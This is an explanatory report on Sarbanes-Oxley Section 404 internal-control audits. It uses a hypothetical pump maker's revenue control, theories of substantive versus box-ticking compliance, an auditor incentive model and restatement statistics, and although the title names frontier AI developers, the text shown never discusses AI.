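# Sarbanes-Oxley Internal Control Mandates: Evidence on Substantive and Box-Ticking Compliance, and What It Predicts for Frontier AI Developers

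## What Section 404 requires and how compliance with it can be judged

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a United States federal law on corporate accounting and auditing, covers internal control over financial reporting. These controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch material errors and fraud in its accounts, meaning those large enough to matter to an investor. Examples include reconciling the ledger with the bank statement and checking that goods have left the warehouse before recording the sale. The managers of a public company must report each year on whether these controls work, and many companies must also pay an outside auditor to test them and publish an opinion. Accounting researchers have studied for two decades whether these requirements improved company accounts or mainly produced paperwork.

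### Why Congress acted

Enron, a Houston energy trader, kept debts and losses off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships. It corrected several years of published earnings in late 2001 and filed for bankruptcy that December. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which made losses look like profits. It filed for bankruptcy a month later. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. The report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the Act as a response to these and similar failures, which had hurt thousands of shareholders and employees.

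Federal law had required public companies to maintain sufficient internal accounting controls since the 1970s, as the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) points out. Before Section 404, however, outsiders had no routine way to learn whether a company had them. Section 404 added a yearly public statement about these controls and, for many companies, an independent test of them.

Congress also moved the oversight of auditors from the profession, which had largely policed itself, to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work, writes the standards they must follow and disciplines firms that break them.

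The remedy was open to doubt from the beginning, because senior executives ran the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and they are the people best placed to override a control. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current standard for control audits, acknowledges that collusion and management override can defeat internal control. It therefore requires auditors to closely examine controls over late or unusual journal entries, management estimates and transactions with related parties. These controls make override harder but can't rule it out.

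### The management assessment and the auditor attestation

Section 404(a) requires each annual report to contain a management assessment, in which management accepts responsibility for the company's internal controls and states whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements to attest to that assessment. This attestation, or control audit, may not be a separate engagement, so the firm examines the accounts and the controls together.

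Management must state whether the company's internal controls are effective. It may not write instead that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a problem, and it may not call the controls effective if they have even one material weakness. *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), the SEC notice containing the first control-audit standard, sets out both rules. A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of several, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected.

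Both reports assess controls as of the last day of the fiscal year. If a control fails from January to August and management replaces it in September, the auditor may base the control opinion on the replacement, provided it has run long enough to test. A company can therefore have bad controls for most of the year and truthfully report good ones, although executives must separately certify every quarter that they have disclosed material changes in controls. Assessing controls at year end has the benefit of giving management a reason to fix problems by then.

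Management must judge whether its controls are effective against a recognized framework that an expert body has developed with public comment. In the United States the usual choice is *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). The auditor uses the same framework as management. The COSO framework covers efficient operations, reliable financial reporting and compliance with the law, but Section 404 concerns only financial reporting and those operating or legal controls that feed into it.

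The PCAOB's standards divide internal control into the same five components as COSO does. The control environment is the integrity and competence of the people in charge. Risk assessment is how the company works out where its accounts could go wrong. Control activities are the individual checks and approvals. Information and communication covers the records and systems used for financial information, and monitoring is how the company finds out that a control has stopped working. Each company designs its own controls rather than following a set list, and the auditor judges whether they are good enough for that company's risks. Some of what matters most is barely documented, and the PCAOB warns that documentary evidence of management's "philosophy and operating style" might not exist.

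### From Auditing Standard No. 2 to Auditing Standard No. 5

The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2) in March 2004, and larger companies had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after November 15 of that year. Auditors gave two opinions under the standard, one on whether management had assessed the controls fairly and one on whether the controls were effective. When management disclosed a material weakness, the auditor would approve management's assessment but find the controls ineffective in the same report.

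The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) (AS 5), now numbered AS 2201, replaced AS 2 for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2007. Under AS 5, the auditor gives a single opinion, on the controls themselves. The larger change is in how the auditor decides what to test. Working from the top down, the auditor starts with the financial statements, identifies which accounts could be materially wrong and how, and picks the controls that address those risks. The auditor need not test a control that could fail without a reasonable possibility of material error. For lower-risk controls, the auditor may rely on the company's internal auditors. In later years the auditor may also test less where earlier results were good, but should vary the tests so that staff cannot predict them.

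According to GAO, the PCAOB meant the rewrite to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. GAO had also reported in 2013 that attestation costs had fallen for companies of all sizes since 2004, though some of that decline may be due to learning. The rewrite changed the wording of the definition of a material weakness but not the legal threshold. AS 2 required "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement not being prevented or detected, and AS 5 requires a "reasonable possibility". Both phrases refer to the same accounting rule on contingencies and cover the same two bands of likelihood in it, "reasonably possible" and "probable". AS 5 did change the definition of a significant deficiency, the next grade down. AS 2 tied it to the chance of a misstatement that was "more than inconsequential", while AS 5 leaves the auditor to judge what deserves the attention of those who oversee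 the company's reporting.

This discretion lets auditors stop testing trivial controls and spend the time on difficult estimates, but it also lets an auditor under fee pressure call a difficult control low-risk and accept thin evidence for it. The text of the standard doesn't show which happened more often.

### Which companies are exempt

Almost every public company must make the management assessment. Whether it also needs the attestation depends on its size, and Congress and the SEC have widened the exemption three times. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, for which the SEC had repeatedly postponed the requirement. In 2012 the JOBS Act exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC added a revenue test, mainly for firms such as young biotechnology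 companies, which can have a large float but almost no sales. In 2026 the SEC proposed widening the exemption again. The table gives the categories that GAO listed as of June 2025. "Accelerated" means that a company must file its reports earlier.

| Category | Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filer | Under $75 million | Any | Exempt |
| Non-accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Exempt |
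| Accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Required, unless an emerging growth company |
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million or more | Any | Required |
| Emerging growth company | Any | Under $1.235 billion, plus other criteria | Exempt for up to five years |

The thresholds for leaving a category are lower than those for entering it, so that a company near the line does not switch categories every year. Under the SEC (2020) rule, a company stops being an accelerated filer when its float falls below $60 million, and stops being a large accelerated filer when its float falls below $560 million. A company can also leave a category under the revenue test. The SEC estimated that the companies newly exempted by the 2020 change were worth about $95 billion in total, compared with about $585 billion for companies covered by the emerging-growth exemption.

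Supporters of the revenue test told the SEC that revenue reflects a company's complexity and its ability to bear the cost better than share price does. Opponents replied that a low-revenue company may have inexperienced accountants, hard accounting questions and a lot of investors' money at stake. They also doubted the value of a management assessment when management knows that no auditor will challenge it. An exempt company's auditor must still understand the controls in order to audit the accounts, and must tell the audit committee (the directors who oversee reporting) about any serious weakness it finds. But the auditor gives no opinion on the controls and need not test them as widely as it would to give one.

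### One control from start to finish

A hypothetical company makes industrial pumps. It has revenue of $300 million and a public float of $400 million, and it is no longer an emerging growth company, so it must obtain the attestation. Its auditor treats an error of $3 million as material.

The risk is that the company records sales in the wrong period. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) traces misstatements to arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules and fraud, and any of these could cause a sale to be misdated here. A clerk might mistype a date, an accountant might misread the delivery terms, or a sales manager who is short of target might book an October delivery in September.

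Under the written control, the corporate controller, who heads the accounting staff, has until the fifth working day of each month to list every sale above $50,000 booked in the last five days of the previous month. She compares each sale with the contract and the carrier's delivery record, reverses any that were booked too early, and sends the chief financial officer a summary. The file should hold the list, the contracts and delivery records, her notes on each doubtful sale, any correcting entries and the summary.

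The auditor begins with a walkthrough, following one sale from order to ledger and asking staff along the way what they do. The auditor then assesses the control's design, which means judging whether it would catch a material error if a competent person carried it out as written. The control checks individual transactions, which makes it far more precise than a glance at total revenue. But it would miss sixty premature sales of just under $50,000, which would total nearly $3 million, so the auditor needs to know how likely that is. The auditor must also establish that the computer query used to produce the list picks up every warehouse, because reviewing the list provides no evidence about sales missing from it.

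Then the auditor tests whether the control operates. The auditor must judge how many months to test. Compliance Week, a trade publication, observed that AS 2 did not specify how much testing is enough, and the current standard ties the evidence required to risk instead of giving a number. Asking people is the weakest kind of test and never suffices alone. Observing them is better, inspecting documents is better still, and redoing the check is best. Suppose the auditor picks March, September and December. (The December review takes place in January, so part of the testing has to wait until after year end.) The auditor finds no problems in March. For September, the auditor reruns the review and finds five sales above the threshold. Three have delivery records in the file, and two have only the controller's initials. The goods for one of those two, a $180,000 sale, reached the customer on October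 4.

That is an exception, but under PCAOB rules a control can have some deviations and still count as effective, because the law requires reasonable assurance, not perfection. A sample of three, however, leaves little room for deviations. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses*, which is not PCAOB guidance, explains that if the auditor designed the sample expecting no deviations, even one means the test did not provide the intended confidence. So the auditor tests three more months and finds more bare initials in June. The control is not operating as written, which is a deficiency in operation. If the query had left out a warehouse, that would have been a deficiency in design.

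Grading depends on what could have gone wrong. The $180,000 that did go wrong does not set the grade. The auditor asks whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a misstatement, and how large it could be. Sales in the last five days of a quarter come to about $8 million, and that is roughly the most by which the company could overstate them. The grade then turns on what else stands in the way:

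- Suppose the system refuses to book any sale until the carrier scans the delivery, and the auditor has tested that block. Little can slip through, and the lapse is an ordinary deficiency.
- Suppose instead that the only backstop is the chief financial officer's monthly comparison of profit margins by product line, which reliably exposes errors above $1 million. It would catch a material error but miss a good deal below that. The auditor could reasonably call this a significant deficiency.
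- With no backstop precise enough to catch a $3 million error, it is a material weakness. The auditor must issue an adverse control opinion, even though the only error anyone found was small and the company has corrected it.

A correct revenue total for the year would make no difference, because the definition also covers quarterly accounts. If the chief financial officer had knowingly arranged the early booking, the fraud itself would be an indicator of a material weakness, whatever its size. The graded examples in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* included a similar case, in which nobody reviewed changes to standard sales contracts for their effect on the timing and amount of revenue.

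A deficiency's severity also determines who is told about it. The auditor reports ordinary deficiencies to management and significant ones to the audit committee. Only a material weakness leads to an adverse opinion that investors can read, and the auditor has no duty to search for less severe deficiencies. For most companies in most years, the public record of the control audit therefore shows only whether the auditor judged the controls effective.

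### The same control, done in substance and done for the file

In one version of the pump company, the controller uses the monthly list to look for sales that should not be there. She calls the warehouse when a delivery date looks suspicious. In the first week of October, she reviews the September sales and finds the one that did not reach the customer until October 4. She reverses it and asks why that salesman's orders always bunch at the end of the quarter. She learns that he has been promising customers free returns by email, and she changes how the company books his contracts.

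In the other version, she opens the list on the afternoon of the deadline, sees that the total looks about normal, initials each line and files it. If a number stands out, she asks the sales manager for an explanation and copies it down. The file contains a list, initials, explanations and a summary, all completed on time. Someone who checked only whether the documents existed would pass both companies, and might prefer the second because its file is tidier.

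The PCAOB's staff addressed this problem in the 2013 alert, after several years of inspections had turned up poor control audits. They wrote that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. They told auditors to find out what steps the reviewer took, repeat the analysis, compare the results, and look at what the company corrected afterwards. They also wrote that a procedure that works to prevent or detect misstatements is generally more precise than one that merely identifies and explains differences, a distinction that closely fits the two controllers. The threshold at which a reviewer starts asking questions matters too, because a company can write a control that never finds anything by setting that threshold close to the size of a material error.

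Repeating the work is a much better test than looking for initials, but the auditor sees only a handful of months, and the controller knows roughly which documents the auditor will want. The auditor also cannot conclude that a control works just because nobody found an error, since there may have been no error to catch.

### What each kind of compliance would lead us to observe

Substantive compliance changes how people do the work, so that the harm the rule targets is less likely or is discovered sooner. Box-ticking compliance produces the required documents and tests without that change. Researchers can't watch a company's controller at work, so they have to judge compliance from indirect evidence.

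Errors in published accounts are the most direct evidence of whether compliance is substantive. Substantive compliance should lead companies under the mandate to publish fewer material misstatements than similar companies outside it, while box-ticking should leave the error rate unchanged. Researchers cannot count misstatements that stay hidden, so they count restatements, which are corrections of accounts already published. Better controls can temporarily increase restatements by uncovering old mistakes, so a rise just after the mandate took effect is compatible with either kind of compliance. A lasting fall is better evidence of substantive compliance, provided detection did not weaken at the same time.

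Whether weakness reports give early warning may better distinguish substantive compliance from box-ticking. The PCAOB stated in AS 2, as published by the SEC, that information on controls should provide "an early warning" to people who can insist on improvements. Companies that comply substantively should report material weaknesses before the errors surface, while those that tick boxes should report them afterwards. The order matters because the PCAOB lists a restatement that corrects a material error as an indicator of a material weakness. A company that restates therefore tends to admit weak controls afterwards, however little anyone had tested them. Weakness reports can thus correlate with restatements even when they gave no early warning.

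Remediation is harder to judge from outside, because companies report a weakness as fixed whether they repaired it in substance or only on paper. A substantive repair, such as hiring someone who understands revenue accounting or replacing the system, reduces errors in that area, while a paper repair just adds a new policy and a signature line. The difference shows up later, if the same weakness comes back or the company has to correct the same account again.

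Hours and fees are the easiest evidence to count but probably the weakest, because substantive and box-ticking compliance both cost money. It is more useful to know whether the hours went to judgment-heavy accounts and repeating the work, or to documenting routine controls whose failure could hardly cause a material error. Very low effort is a sign of box-ticking, because investigating a doubtful sale takes time, but high effort is consistent with either kind of compliance.

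A company can comply substantively with some controls and tick boxes on others. The pump maker might reconcile its bank accounts scrupulously but initial its revenue list without reading it. Compliance can also change over time, and a control that someone ran carefully in its first year may be only a signature by the fifth. The PCAOB requires every control opinion to include a warning that compliance with a company's procedures may deteriorate. Junior staff may follow their controls exactly while an executive bypasses the ones meant for him. If a study finds only a small average effect of Section 404, the effect could be weak everywhere, or it could be strong on routine errors and almost absent on fraud by senior executives.

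## Theories of why control mandates produce real control or paperwork

Scholars developed most theories about whether a mandate like Section 404 produces real control from earlier audits and compliance programs, before large companies published their first control reports. The theories are therefore useful as predictions, although some of them predict the same things.

### Why a mandate might produce paperwork

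Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, developed the best-known theory of why control mandates produce paperwork. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) attributed the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that audits often have dysfunctional effects on the organizations audited. Auditors can check only work that leaves a record, so organizations that expect an audit arrange their work to produce records, for example by setting numerical targets or requiring signatures. Staff then give more attention to the parts of the job that auditors will see.

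Power (2004) discussed Section 404 in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a few months before large companies had to comply. He separated the primary risk, that the accounts are materially wrong, from the secondary risk, that the auditor loses money or reputation over them. At the pump company, the diligent controller was attending to the primary risk, while the one who kept a tidy file was attending to her own secondary risk of being blamed. Power thought professions were putting more and more effort into the secondary risk. He considered this rational for each firm but dangerous for society, which gave auditors a monopoly so that they would deal with the primary risk.

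In a later book, *Organized Uncertainty*, Power argued that the trail of documents a company produces about itself matters more than any outside inspection. In his account, companies follow orderly procedures because they fear sanctions and want to be able to show that they did everything reasonable. Magne (2011) reviewed the book and found the argument hard to dismiss, but he wanted field studies and noted that Power drew mostly on the financial industry. If Power is right, a company that no longer has to get an auditor's attestation will keep much of its control paperwork.

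Power (2024) acknowledged in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* that critics also complained the theory lacked a mechanism to explain why the effects of auditing persist. He answered with the model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021), where he argued that people who keep an audit trail become disposed to go on producing one. He added that auditing does not inherently undermine an organization's real purposes and may even serve them. So the theory explains why control documents multiply, but it doesn't by itself imply that the accounts won't improve.

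Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar, makes the more specific claim that auditing changes which controls a company chooses. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham 2025), testimony to Congress that reprints parts of his 2004 article on internal controls, distinguishes effective controls from auditable ones. He argues that lawmakers require controls because they distrust managers, then require an audit because they distrust the controls. Auditors can test only certain kinds of control, so companies build those. His example is a university proposal that academics with research grants fill in time sheets. An auditor could have checked the time sheets easily, but academics would have had a reason to read more and to write or teach less, and perfect time sheets would have been no evidence that the research was good.

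But outsiders cannot tell an effective control that leaves no evidence from one that does not exist. If the pump company's controller says she is good at spotting suspicious sales, investors have only her word for it. Cunningham also made this argument while testifying in favor of exempting more companies from the attestation.

Law professor Kimberly Krawiec put more weight on companies' strategic behavior in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), which examined the many US laws that treat a company more leniently if it has an "effective" compliance program. Under federal sentencing guidelines from 1991, for example, such a program could cut a convicted company's fine by up to 60 percent. The outward signs of a program, such as an ethics code and a reporting hotline, are easy to copy, and courts struggle to tell after a violation whether the program ever worked.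 A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a program and keep breaking it. Honest companies need elaborate programs too, because some employee will eventually break the law and the court will compare the company with its competitors.

Krawiec assumed that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, but she worried that courts can't distinguish them from those who don't. She also expected companies and their lawyers and consultants to fill gaps in the law in their own favor. The amount of testing under Auditing Standard No. 2 was one such gap.

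Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied employment discrimination law, described a similar process that requires no bad faith. Civil rights law prohibited discrimination but left employers to work out how to comply. Personnel managers introduced grievance procedures and written policies, other employers copied them, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. Employers thus in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them. The same could happen under Section 404, because the sponsors of the COSO framework are associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.

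Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test a company's controls, a check that these compliance programs often lacked. Krawiec's and Edelman's theories therefore fit companies exempt from 404(b) best, because only management has to assess the controls there.

### Why a mandate might produce real control

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) points out that Section 404 did not require any company to change its controls. A company may still keep a system that its auditor considers weak, but it has to disclose the weakness. Congress relied on markets and the risk of lawsuits to push companies to fix it. The paper describes one of the Act's two core goals as enlisting auditors to help enforce existing laws against theft and fraud by corporate officers. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, had defended the Act in a 2007 article.

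Deterrence acts on executives personally. Under Section 302 of the Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have evaluated the controls and told the audit committee about any serious deficiencies. Section 906 makes a willfully false certification of the financial reports a crime, with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. An executive who has signed can't easily claim later that nobody told him, so he has a reason to ask. Cunningham, paraphrasing advice from the accounting firm EY, notes that companies in practice collect quarterly certifications from the staff who run each control. The chief executive then has a chain of people who each have something to lose by lying to him. (He also has a chain of signatures, and from outside it is hard to tell which of these he wanted.)

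Punishing one company may also lead others to improve their controls. Ford opens *Toward a New Model for Securities Law Enforcement* with a quotation claiming that a single enforcement action can have this effect on hundreds of companies. All of this depends on executives expecting to get caught. An executive who is already falsifying the accounts may not think a false certification adds much to his risk. Cunningham also objects that officers are certifying systems they are responsible for, and so are biased towards finding them effective.

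Companies may also improve without fear of punishment, because they discover problems as they document their controls. Compliance Week described this as writing down how people should do things and then checking whether they do, though it also reported complaints of "measurement overkill". When the pump company documents its revenue control, it might learn that one warehouse never sends in its delivery records, and that two departments each thought the other was requesting them. Such discoveries should be most common in the first year or two. They should mostly concern honest mistakes, because an executive who books sales early already knows about it.

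A mandate can also strengthen employees who already wanted better controls. A controller who wants to reverse a sales manager's booking has a stronger case if she can say that the auditor will otherwise report a weakness. Internal auditors exposed the WorldCom fraud before the Act existed, so such employees can matter without a mandate, but a mandate may make their job easier. Ethnographic research on safety practices by Susan Silbey and a co-author found that some people in an organization see the regulator as an ally and others as a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their expertise and authority. If that holds for accounting, the benefits of Section 404 should vary a lot between companies. Krawiec suspected compliance staff, among others, of expanding compliance for their own benefit, so a growing compliance department does not favor this theory over Krawiec's.

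### What the auditor stands to gain and lose

How much the attestation adds to the management assessment depends on the auditor's incentives. The client pays the auditor, and an auditor that finds a material weakness immediately faces an argument with management, extra work close to a filing deadline and some risk of losing the client.

If the auditor misses the weakness, there may be no consequences, because the error that the weakness made possible may never happen or may stay hidden. The auditor faces lawsuits and a damaged reputation only if the error surfaces, perhaps years later.

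PCAOB inspectors review audits after they are over and can mostly judge only what is in the file. A test that produces tidy evidence therefore protects the auditor much more than a long conversation that left an experienced partner uneasy about a sales manager, unless someone can write up the conversation convincingly.

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose the pump company's auditor has one spare hour. The auditor could use it to check more initials on purchase approvals, which is easy to document, or to question the contracts behind the quarter-end sales, which matters more. The value of the hour to the auditor is

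V = m(sL − K) + rgP

where

- m is the chance that the hour uncovers a material weakness the auditor would otherwise miss;
- s is the chance that a missed weakness later surfaces as a public misstatement, and L is what the auditor then loses;
- K is the cost to the auditor of telling the client about a weakness;
- r is the chance that inspectors review this work, P is the cost of their criticism, and g is how much the hour reduces the chance of criticism.

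Checking initials pays better when

rP(g_initials − g_contracts) > (m_contracts − m_initials)(sL − K).

The left side is the extra protection against inspectors, and the right side is what the auditor gains by catching more weaknesses. Investors' losses count only to the extent that lawsuits and lost reputation pass them on to the auditor through L.

Take some invented numbers. An hour on initials finds a weakness one time in 1,000, and an hour on contracts five times in 1,000. Missed weaknesses surface 10 percent of the time and cost the auditor $5 million, while reporting one costs $200,000. The right side is then 0.004 × $300,000, or $1,200. Inspectors review the work 10 percent of the time, and criticism costs $200,000. An hour on initials cuts the chance of criticism by 8 percentage points and an hour on contracts by 3, so the left side is $1,000. The auditor questions the contracts,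 but only just, and small changes reverse the choice:

- If missed weaknesses surface 8 percent of the time, the right side falls to $800 and the auditor checks initials.
- If they surface less than 4 percent of the time, finding a weakness costs the auditor more than missing it. The auditor then prefers initials even if inspectors never come.
- If inspectors come twice as often, the left side doubles to $2,000 and the auditor checks initials. More inspection makes the testing worse here, because inspectors find less fault with the tidier file.
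- If inspectors ask what the auditor actually challenged, an hour on contracts might become the better protection. More frequent inspection then pushes the auditor toward the contracts.

Parts of the Act affect these quantities. It gave audit committees, instead of management, the power to hire and pay the auditor, which should reduce K. It also banned many kinds of consulting for audit clients, so an auditor has less revenue to lose with each client. Coates and Srinivasan report that non-audit work fell from almost 51 percent of audit clients' fees in 2002 to about 21 percent in 2005. But a thick file may help the auditor defend against a lawsuit, which is another reason to check initials.

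The model leaves out professional pride. It assumes that the auditor knows beforehand which test matters more and that hours spent on one test come out of another. Cunningham claims that audit teams did take time from difficult accounting judgments to document controls, and that partners answered inspectors' questions about the previous year's controls during the current year's audit. He attributes the first claim to unnamed practitioners and gives no source for the second.

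### Rival and shared predictions

The table sets out what we should see if each theory is right. "Above the line" means a company is large enough to need the auditor attestation.

| Theory | Restatements | Early warnings | Hours | Exemption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditable controls and audit trails (Power, Cunningham) | No lasting fall in accounts that depend on judgment | Mostly about routine controls | Stay high, and go to what is easy to document | Accounts no better above the line; newly exempt companies keep much of their paperwork |
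| Symbolic or cosmetic compliance (Edelman, Krawiec) | No lasting fall, especially where misconduct pays | Clean reports until an error forces an admission | Enough to match other companies | Accounts no better above the line |
| Deterrence | Lasting fall, including in deliberate misstatements | Early disclosure, or a quiet repair before year end | Highest where the risk of error is highest | Better accounts above the line if the auditor does the deterring; little difference if personal certification does |
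| Discovery | Early rise, then a lasting fall in honest errors | Many in the first years | High at first, then lower | Better accounts above the line if exempt companies document less carefully |
| Stronger internal staff | Gradual fall that varies between companies | Staff report weaknesses before the auditor finds them | Shift toward internal staff | Better accounts above the line; newly exempt companies keep some of the gain |

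The theories share some predictions, which therefore can't be used to choose between them. All of them predict higher costs when the mandate begins, and all are compatible with companies keeping their public float just under $75 million to avoid the audit. Managers could be saving money on an audit they consider pointless or preventing a thorough one from finding something they want to hide. An early rise in restatements could mean that control work is uncovering existing errors, but it would also fit Cunningham's claim that this work distracts auditors from difficult accounts.

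Warnings that regularly come before errors would be hard to explain if compliance were only cosmetic. A lack of warnings is weaker evidence that compliance is cosmetic, because an executive who fears the market's reaction may fix a weakness before year end and never have to report it as a material weakness.

If companies above the threshold for auditor attestation had fewer misstatements than those just below it, that would count against the paperwork theories. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the comparison measures only what the auditor adds. Officers of exempt companies sign the same certifications and must also assess their companies' controls. No difference could therefore mean that attestation is mere paperwork, or that certification and self-assessment improved the accounts equally on both sides of the threshold.

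## Trends in restatements and accounting fraud since 2002

Companies that report to the SEC corrected their published accounts 1,869 times in 2006, soon after the first control audits, and 391 times in 2025. The decline is consistent with better controls preventing errors, but thousands of companies stopped reporting to the SEC over those years, and the number of corrections also depends on how hard auditors and regulators look for mistakes.

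### Restatements since 2006

Restatement counts usually come from Audit Analytics, a research firm whose analysts read companies' filings and record each correction. *2019 Financial Restatements* (Whalen, Tanona and Coleman, 2020) gives the firm's counts up to 2019, and later editions continue the series.

| Year | Restatements |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,869 |
| 2009 to 2014 | 831 to 877 each year |
| 2017 | 553 |
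| 2018 | 554 |
| 2019 | 484 |
| 2020 | about 380 |
| 2021 | 1,470 |
| 2022 | 458 |
| 2023 | 434 |
| 2024 | 479 |
| 2025 | 391 |

The jump in 2021 came from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shells that raise money from the public to buy a private business. In April 2021 two SEC officials issued a statement on how SPACs should account for warrants, which give the holder a right to buy shares later. Most SPACs had recorded their warrants as equity at the original value, and many now had to record them as a liability and revalue them every quarter. Audit Analytics' *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022) counts more than 600 restatements over warrants, and more than 500 companies that reclassified redeemable shares. The two issues made up 77 percent of the year's total, and without them restatements fell by 10 percent. The jump is almost no evidence of how well ordinary companies kept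 their books, because it came from hundreds of nearly identical shells making the same mistake.

Restatements then returned to roughly their old level. Bloomberg Law's *Company Accounting Error Fixes Return to Pre-SPAC Boom Levels* (2024) gives the 2022 figure, and *Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* revises the 2024 count to 477 and ranks 2025 second-lowest in its twenty-year database, after 2020.

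Counts of the 2006 peak differ. Cooley's *Audit Analytics Reviews Financial Restatements in 2017*, a law firm's summary of an earlier edition, gives 1,859, and Cunningham gives 1,788 from the 2025 edition. These differences probably arise because Audit Analytics keeps revising its past data, for example by merging corrections that a company filed in quick succession and deleting restatements that were announced but never made. All of these figures count restatements, and some companies restated more than once, so the 1,869 restatements in 2006 came from 1,638 companies. The estimated share of companies restating in 2006 changed more, from 17.0 percent in Audit Analytics' *2020 Financial Restatements* (2021) to 13.6 percent a year later, so small changes in the series mean little.

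The long fall is too large for such revisions to explain, but part of it reflects a shrinking market. Whalen and colleagues put the number of companies that could have restated at 12,847 in 2007 and 7,636 in 2019, a drop of 41 percent. If restatements had fallen only in proportion, there would have been about 1,100 in 2019. There were 484, so the remaining companies did restate less often.

Cunningham reads the same series differently, concluding that the Act had not materially reduced reporting errors. He told Congress that restatements "never vanished" and were rising again, citing a 2024 count more than 25 percent above the 2020 count. But the 2020 count was the lowest on record, and the count fell 18 percent in the year after 2024.

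### Serious corrections and minor ones

Most restatements are minor. A reissuance restatement, or "Big R", corrects an error so large that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts. A domestic company must announce that the accounts are unreliable within four business days, and then publish corrected ones. A revision, or "little r", corrects an error that was immaterial in earlier years but would distort the current year's accounts if corrected all at once. The Center for Audit Quality counted 1,352 reissuances and 4,441 revisions from 2013 to 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Restatement Trends* (2024).

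Serious restatements, known as reissuances, fell by more than 90 percent between 2006 and 2020, faster than restatements overall. Whalen and colleagues count 949 in 2006, 110 in 2017 and 85 in 2019, and Audit Analytics found 79 in 2020. The rule requiring companies to announce reissuances took effect in August 2004, so this series has no baseline from before the Act.

The fall in reissuances can't be mainly due to companies relabeling serious errors as minor, although managers had a motive to do so. Audit Analytics pointed out in 2021 that the SEC's proposed rule on recovering executive pay applied after a reissuance but not after a revision. The final rule, from 2022, covers both. If relabeling explained the whole fall, the average size of all restatements should have stayed about the same. Instead, the average reduction in net income at companies on the main exchanges fell from $21.3 million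 in 2005 to $1.2 million in 2019, and the average period corrected fell from 739 days to 451. These averages are noisy, and a few huge corrections pushed the income effect back up to $17.6 million in 2020.

A company can also avoid restating altogether by judging an error immaterial to both the old and the current accounts. It may then correct the error in the current period, and Audit Analytics doesn't count that as a restatement. Nobody knows how often companies call material errors immaterial to avoid restating.

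Serious restatements have become somewhat more common again. Zank (2024) cites a *Financial Times* count of 140 companies that reissued accounts in the first ten months of 2024, up from 122 a year earlier and a nine-year high excluding SPACs. Clients of a few auditors account for a good part of the recent restatements. According to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*, clients of two firms, Marcum and BF Borgers, restated more than two hundred annual reports over four years, and 72 percent of their restatements were reissuances.

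### Adverse reports on controls

Audit Analytics also tracks how often companies and auditors find internal controls ineffective. The table's figures come from *SOX 404 Disclosures* (Whalen and Manyak, 2020), except the 454 adverse opinions in 2004, which Cooley reports from the same database. The last column covers companies that file a management assessment without an auditor's opinion.

| Fiscal year | Adverse control opinions | Share of all control opinions | Share of management-only assessments that were adverse |
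|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 454 | 15.9% | Not yet required |
| 2005 | 492 | 12.6% | Not yet required |
| 2010 | 141 | 3.5% | Over 30% |
| 2016 | 247 | 6.7% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 190 | 5.2% | About 40% |
| 2019 | 227 | 6.3% | About 39% |

The share of adverse opinions on internal controls fell from 2004 to 2010. This fits the discovery theory, in which companies find their weaknesses and repair them, but auditors also switched during this period to Auditing Standard No. 5, which let them test less. From 2010, PCAOB inspectors checked whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls, and often found that they did not. The share of adverse opinions then nearly doubled by 2016. Whalen and Manyak attribute the rise partly to the inspections. Restatements were flat or falling at the time, so stricter auditing seems a more likely cause than worsening controls.

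The series has a break in 2020, when the SEC's new revenue test exempted many companies from the control audit. Audit Analytics reports in *SOX 404 Disclosures* that control opinions fell 11.5 percent that year, and it puts the adverse share at 4.6 percent. The adverse share improved partly because some companies with weak controls no longer needed an opinion.

Among management-only assessments, by contrast, the adverse share rose every year from 2008 to a peak of 40.9 percent in 2014 and has stayed close to 40 percent since. In fiscal 2025, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, the adverse share was 37.3 percent among non-accelerated filers and 3.8 percent among large accelerated filers. Of all adverse management reports, 76 percent were repeats from companies that had reported ineffective controls before. The most common weakness, cited in 83.6 percent of the reports, was too few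 accounting staff or staff with too little training.

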